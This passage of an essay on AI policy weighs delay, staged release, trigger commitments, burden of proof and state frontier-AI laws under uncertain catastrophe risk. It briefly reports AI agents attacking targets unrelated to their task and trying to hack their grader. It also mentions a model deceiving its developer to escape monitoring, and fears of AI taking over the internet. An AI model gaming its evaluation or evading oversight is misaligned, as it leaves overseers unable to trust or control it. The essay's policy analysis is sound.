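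Joshua Gans responded that this depends on where the knowledge comes from. If regulators discover harms only when people use AI, delay postpones the discovery as well as the harm. That strengthens the case for faster adoption, especially if people can withdraw AI afterwards.

For AI catastrophe, it matters a great deal whether years without a disaster are evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and that dangerous AI would cause a catastrophe in any given year with a probability of 10 per cent. After five quiet years, the chance that AI is dangerous should fall to

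(0.05 × 0.9⁵) / (0.05 × 0.9⁵ + 0.95) ≈ 3.0%.

That is just below the 3.1 per cent at which Proceed overtakes Staged in the original table. But if AI can be dangerous only at a level of capability that nobody has reached, a catastrophe was impossible in those five years, whether or not more advanced AI is dangerous. The absence of one is then no evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 5 per cent.

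The best argument for learning by use is that people have found faults in real systems that they would not have found by thinking. OpenAI has long given roughly this reason for releasing its systems in stages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a related argument about building them. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

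If Amodei is right, people would learn most from a pause that comes after AI systems are capable enough to show the problem but before they are capable enough to make it fatal. For example, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt, so people could investigate. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

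The argument doesn't require anyone to release more powerful systems to the public. During a halt, researchers could still study existing models, including Amodei's gold mine, but they could not study faults that appear only in more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason to stop, because the first system to show the decisive fault might be the last anyone builds. Amodei takes it as a reason to advance slowly. They disagree about whether the faults of weaker systems give enough warning.

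### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide while this disagreement continues. The second International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

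The dilemma gets worse as AI progress speeds up. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). During a one-year safety study, AI now makes about as much progress as it used to make in two years. Unless safety research speeds up as much, its results will describe systems that are further out of date.

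METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it is very unsure of that figure. It sees no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but is not confident about this either. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot judge these points for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

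Together with AISI's findings on monitoring, this undermines an assumption behind "wait and see", that the government will know more later. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the government knows more about the land next year than it does now. But if a government delays regulation while companies keep building, next year's newest systems will be more capable and may be harder to monitor, so it may know less about them than it knows about today's. Delaying the technology avoids this problem because the systems under study stay the same.

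### Commitments that test results trigger

One response to the evidence dilemma, a form of adaptive planning, is to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to act on. A company or government promises that if a test shows a certain level of capability, it will add particular safeguards or stop until they are ready. People who think AI is safe then don't have to take precautions they consider unnecessary, but they are committed to act if they turn out to be wrong.

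Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has been met. The company's safety policy has thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgment that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

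METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had probably been crossed too.

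A trigger therefore needs a rule for uncertain measurements. Suppose a law required a pause once AI had doubled the pace of research. If the estimated speedup were 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, a company could say the speedup was below the limit and a critic could say it might be well above. The law could settle this by specifying which figure counts. Using the top of the interval would trigger the pause earlier and cause more false alarms, while using the bottom would cause fewer false alarms but trigger the pause later. Which is better depends on whether a needless pause or a late one would do more damage, and lawmakers can debate that before anyone runs the test.

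The measurements also have to be shared. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capability, and think annual assessments could be too slow to catch it. AI companies are best placed to measure this automation, but each has reasons not to share what it finds, including competition and fear of regulation. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that companies agree on common measurements or that governments arrange for them to share information.

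### A wait of 60 to 90 days

At the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would make a company that had trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement, each perhaps faster than the last. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

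The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Amodei's new offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says the offer is like slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Some politicians agree that the companies should stop. Congressman Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, repeated his call for one on the day Amodei's essay appeared (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

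In the two-period example, a short wait can be worthwhile even when a longer one could be much better. Suppose a short wait reduces the benefit of benign AI by 2, instead of the 20 lost in a long wait. With a 5 per cent chance of danger, the short wait's average loss is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and its average gain is 50q, where q is its chance of revealing the danger. It is therefore worthwhile even if q is only 4 per cent. If q is 10 per cent for the short wait and 80 per cent for the long one, the net gain is 3.1 from the short wait and 21 from the long one, even though the long wait's average loss is ten times as large.

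Two recent cases give some idea of what people can learn or repair in 60 to 90 days. METR's investigation of Anthropic took about that long, and at the end the researchers were still unsure how to interpret much of the evidence on the fairly narrow question of how fast the company was progressing. AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident it reported in August and resumed most of its work around the beginning of October, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and reassessing its test design. A wait of this length therefore looks long enough to fix a known weakness, but probably too short to find out whether a new kind of system is hiding dangerous aims.

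Repeated waits would add up. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might take the company from the start of runaway self-improvement to the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer total is at least as long as the lead of six to 12 months that Amodei thinks American companies have over China, although each wait would delay them by less than its full length because their staff could keep working with older models. If China did not slow down too, Amodei's plan would depend on export controls and security to preserve the lead.

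AISI resumed its tests once it had made a set of specific changes, however long that took. Amodei's proposed wait would end on a fixed date unless an agency extended it. He also wants regulators to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would tie progress to evidence more directly, but he has not proposed values for the thresholds.

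## Who has to justify what

Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block AI models. Regulators with that power would sometimes see test results that showed neither danger nor safety. The outcome would then depend on who bore the burden of proof, which is the duty to convince the decision maker. The company could go ahead if the regulator bore that burden, but would have to wait if the burden was its own.

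In the running example, suppose everyone accepts that the chance that AI is dangerous lies between the sceptical forecasters' 0.12 per cent and the concerned forecasters' 20 per cent. Staged has a higher expected value than Proceed if the chance is above about 3.1 per cent. Neither developers nor people who want restrictions can show which side of that threshold the true figure is on, so the choice depends on who bears the burden of proof. With the same evidence, the choice is Proceed if people who want restrictions must show that the figure is above the threshold, and Staged if developers must show that it is below.

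The standard of proof also matters. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. By that standard, a regulator who had to prove danger, and put its chance at 40 per cent, would have to allow Proceed, with an expected value of −340, although Staged would be worth 22. A developer who had to prove safety beyond any doubt would always be held at Halt, even if the chance of danger were one in a million. A more sensible standard would reflect how bad each mistake would be, as the 3.1 per cent threshold does.

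More's proactionary principle puts the burden of justification on those who would restrict a technology, while strong versions of the precautionary principle put it on those who would build one. *The Proactionary Principle* likens precaution to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an activity before trial, except that the advocates of precaution never have to persuade a court or answer for the harm precaution does. One could also ask each side for a justification in proportion to what it would impose on others. The maker of a system that might kill strangers would need a stronger justification than the maker of a spelling checker, and a government that banned research would need a stronger one than a government that asked for a report.

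### The argument from legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor give a political reason for placing the burden of justification on those who want restrictions. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people who lose from the policy. Their example is a limit on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a limit would require the people and companies who benefit from these models to give them up because of a speculative danger. A private company may use whatever forecasts it likes, since it does not govern anyone.

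They conclude that only people who call for restrictions have to defend their probability estimates, including against the suspicion that the estimates are inflated. They would scrutinize low estimates in the same way if anyone ever used them to justify limiting freedom.

Tokson replies that this principle would, if taken seriously, invalidate a great deal of existing law and prevent most new regulation. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks.

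The reply succeeds against the principle as worded. But Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that explanation matters most when a policy is burdensome, and that satisfying every reasonable person is less critical for a lower-stakes measure, such as preparing for economic disruption. This milder version allows most ordinary regulation. It also replaces a fixed rule with a requirement that varies, and it is hard to see why the requirement should vary with the burden of a restriction but not with the size of the possible harm.

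The argument also leaves out the people who bear the risk. Someone who has never used AI could die in an AI catastrophe without having been asked for her consent. A company's belief that its next model is safe enough is controversial too, and she can reasonably reject it. If the state owes a developer an explanation for limiting what he builds, it seems to owe her one for letting him endanger her life.

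Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the state has to meet a higher standard than a company because the state uses force, while the company only takes risks. The difference is real, but preventing people from harming one another is the least controversial use of state force. Nobody expects the neighbours of an explosives warehouse to prove that it will blow up before the state may inspect it.

The appeal to consent also goes too far if it gives everyone exposed to a risk a veto. Nobody could then drive, because drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Pedestrians get speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance instead. By analogy, people exposed to risks from AI can demand reasons and precautions, but not proof that nothing will go wrong.

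### A cheap measure and a costly one

Suppose a duty to report serious incidents costs 0.01 in the running example, whether or not AI is dangerous, and prevents 1 per cent of the damage that dangerous AI would do under Proceed. The duty saves 10 if AI is dangerous, so it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.1 per cent. Even the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 per cent is higher than that. It therefore hardly matters who bears the burden of justification, because the government can justify the duty to sceptics with their own estimate, which satisfies the legitimacy argument, and people exposed to the risk get some protection.

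A ban on further development (Halt), by contrast, is better than Proceed only if the chance of danger is above about 9.1 per cent. The government could not justify a ban to the sceptical group, and companies could not justify carrying on to the concerned group, so whichever side bears the burden of justification loses. Asking each side for justification in proportion to what it imposes does not break the deadlock, because a ban would take away cures and income, while carrying on would expose everyone to a risk of death.

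It does suggest looking for a less drastic measure. If Staged is available, Halt is the best option only when the probability of catastrophe is above 58.3 per cent, far above even the concerned group's estimate. Someone who wants a ban then has to explain why testing would not be enough, for example by arguing that the tests could miss the danger.

It also makes sense to divide the burden according to who holds the evidence. If critics had to prove that a company's models were dangerous, the company could win by disclosing little. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion. A government could require companies to produce the evidence while accepting that it must justify any restriction itself.

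### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have divided the burden in roughly this way. Their laws are California's SB 53 (archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly). All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

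The laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, and none of them specifies a probability. They define it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

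| Law | Published safety framework | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Yearly independent audit | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | 15 days | No | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | 72 hours | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* are the sources for the California and Illinois penalties. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In all three states, a developer must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious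 injury. Some incidents count before anyone is hurt. One example is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A large developer's framework has to describe how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. The developer chooses the thresholds but must then keep to its own framework. A state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its promises without proving that a model is dangerous, but the company doesn't have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. This approach is weak because a company can comply by publishing a lax framework and keeping to it. California and New York legislators wrote in the statement of intent that safety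 will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but they did not include this among the duties.

New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts but no evidence of safety, so it does not work as a safety licence. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended text contains no such ban.

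The Illinois audit tests whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The auditor can see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and must be paid the same whatever the findings. The technology industry group TechNet objected that the state would be asking private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Auditors will need judgement to apply a framework that the company wrote, but without an outside check the company would judge its own compliance.

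European Union officials can evaluate models themselves and restrict them, as well as check companies' promises. The EU's computing threshold is also ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations (Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). Officials who use these powers still have to decide how much evidence of danger justifies keeping a model off the market.

### The companies' warnings in court

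On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They sued under California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

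Plaintiffs normally bear the burden of proof, and the plaintiffs in this case hope to meet it partly with the defendants' own statements. In their complaint, they accuse the companies of assigning "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disasters that include the death of everyone on Earth. They quote Elon Musk's warning that AI could destroy civilisation, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* also reports that Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four.

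These statements partly answer the argument from legitimacy, since a company can hardly dismiss a belief as unreasonable when its own chief executive holds it. But the belief is still a guess. A freeze would also harm people who never made such statements, such as patients who might benefit from a better model. And the plaintiffs' case for a freeze requires that stopping five American companies would make people safer, which depends partly on what foreign developers do.

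Other plaintiffs have divided the burden differently. According to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a demand that resembles Staged. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users and also asked the courts to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. That demand puts the whole burden on the builder and would amount to a ban for as long as nobody knows how to ensure alignment.

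### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, sees the companies' warnings as lobbying. He accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules against competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces the accusation to October 2025. In August 2026, Sacks called a proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that China would win while models waited to be tested.

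Rules that make builders prove safety can favour large companies. If approval costs $20 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $10 million cannot afford to apply. The state laws reduce this problem by applying the heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Sacks conceded in October that parts of a federal bill written by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)), but objected that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually catch much smaller firms. Fixed thresholds do catch more models over time, and Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed even 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. California's law requires a state department to recommend each year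 whether to update the definitions.

Regulatory capture is a reason to write the rules carefully, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. Sacks has called loss of control a legitimate worry that companies exaggerate. If the warnings help the companies commercially, they are weaker evidence than the plaintiffs in San Francisco suppose, because an admission is most credible when it hurts the person making it. But the plaintiffs share the worry, and they have no AI models to protect from competition.

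When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they already have reason to be careful because they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, people would know that the call had been a bid for regulatory capture. He also denied that METR is independent, saying it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. A duty to produce evidence does little good if the two sides cannot agree on who should examine it, which is another argument for conflict-of-interest rules like those in Illinois.

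Sacks's challenge is a reasonable test of sincerity, but failing it would not prove bad faith. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rival, so each could sincerely want to slow down, but only if the other does too. Sacks tells them to agree not to build superintelligence, but he dismisses their request for relief from antitrust law, which can make agreements between competitors illegal. Anthropic's delay to its next training run meets a small part of his challenge, but six weeks is too short to show whether the company would keep waiting if it began to lose its lead as a result.
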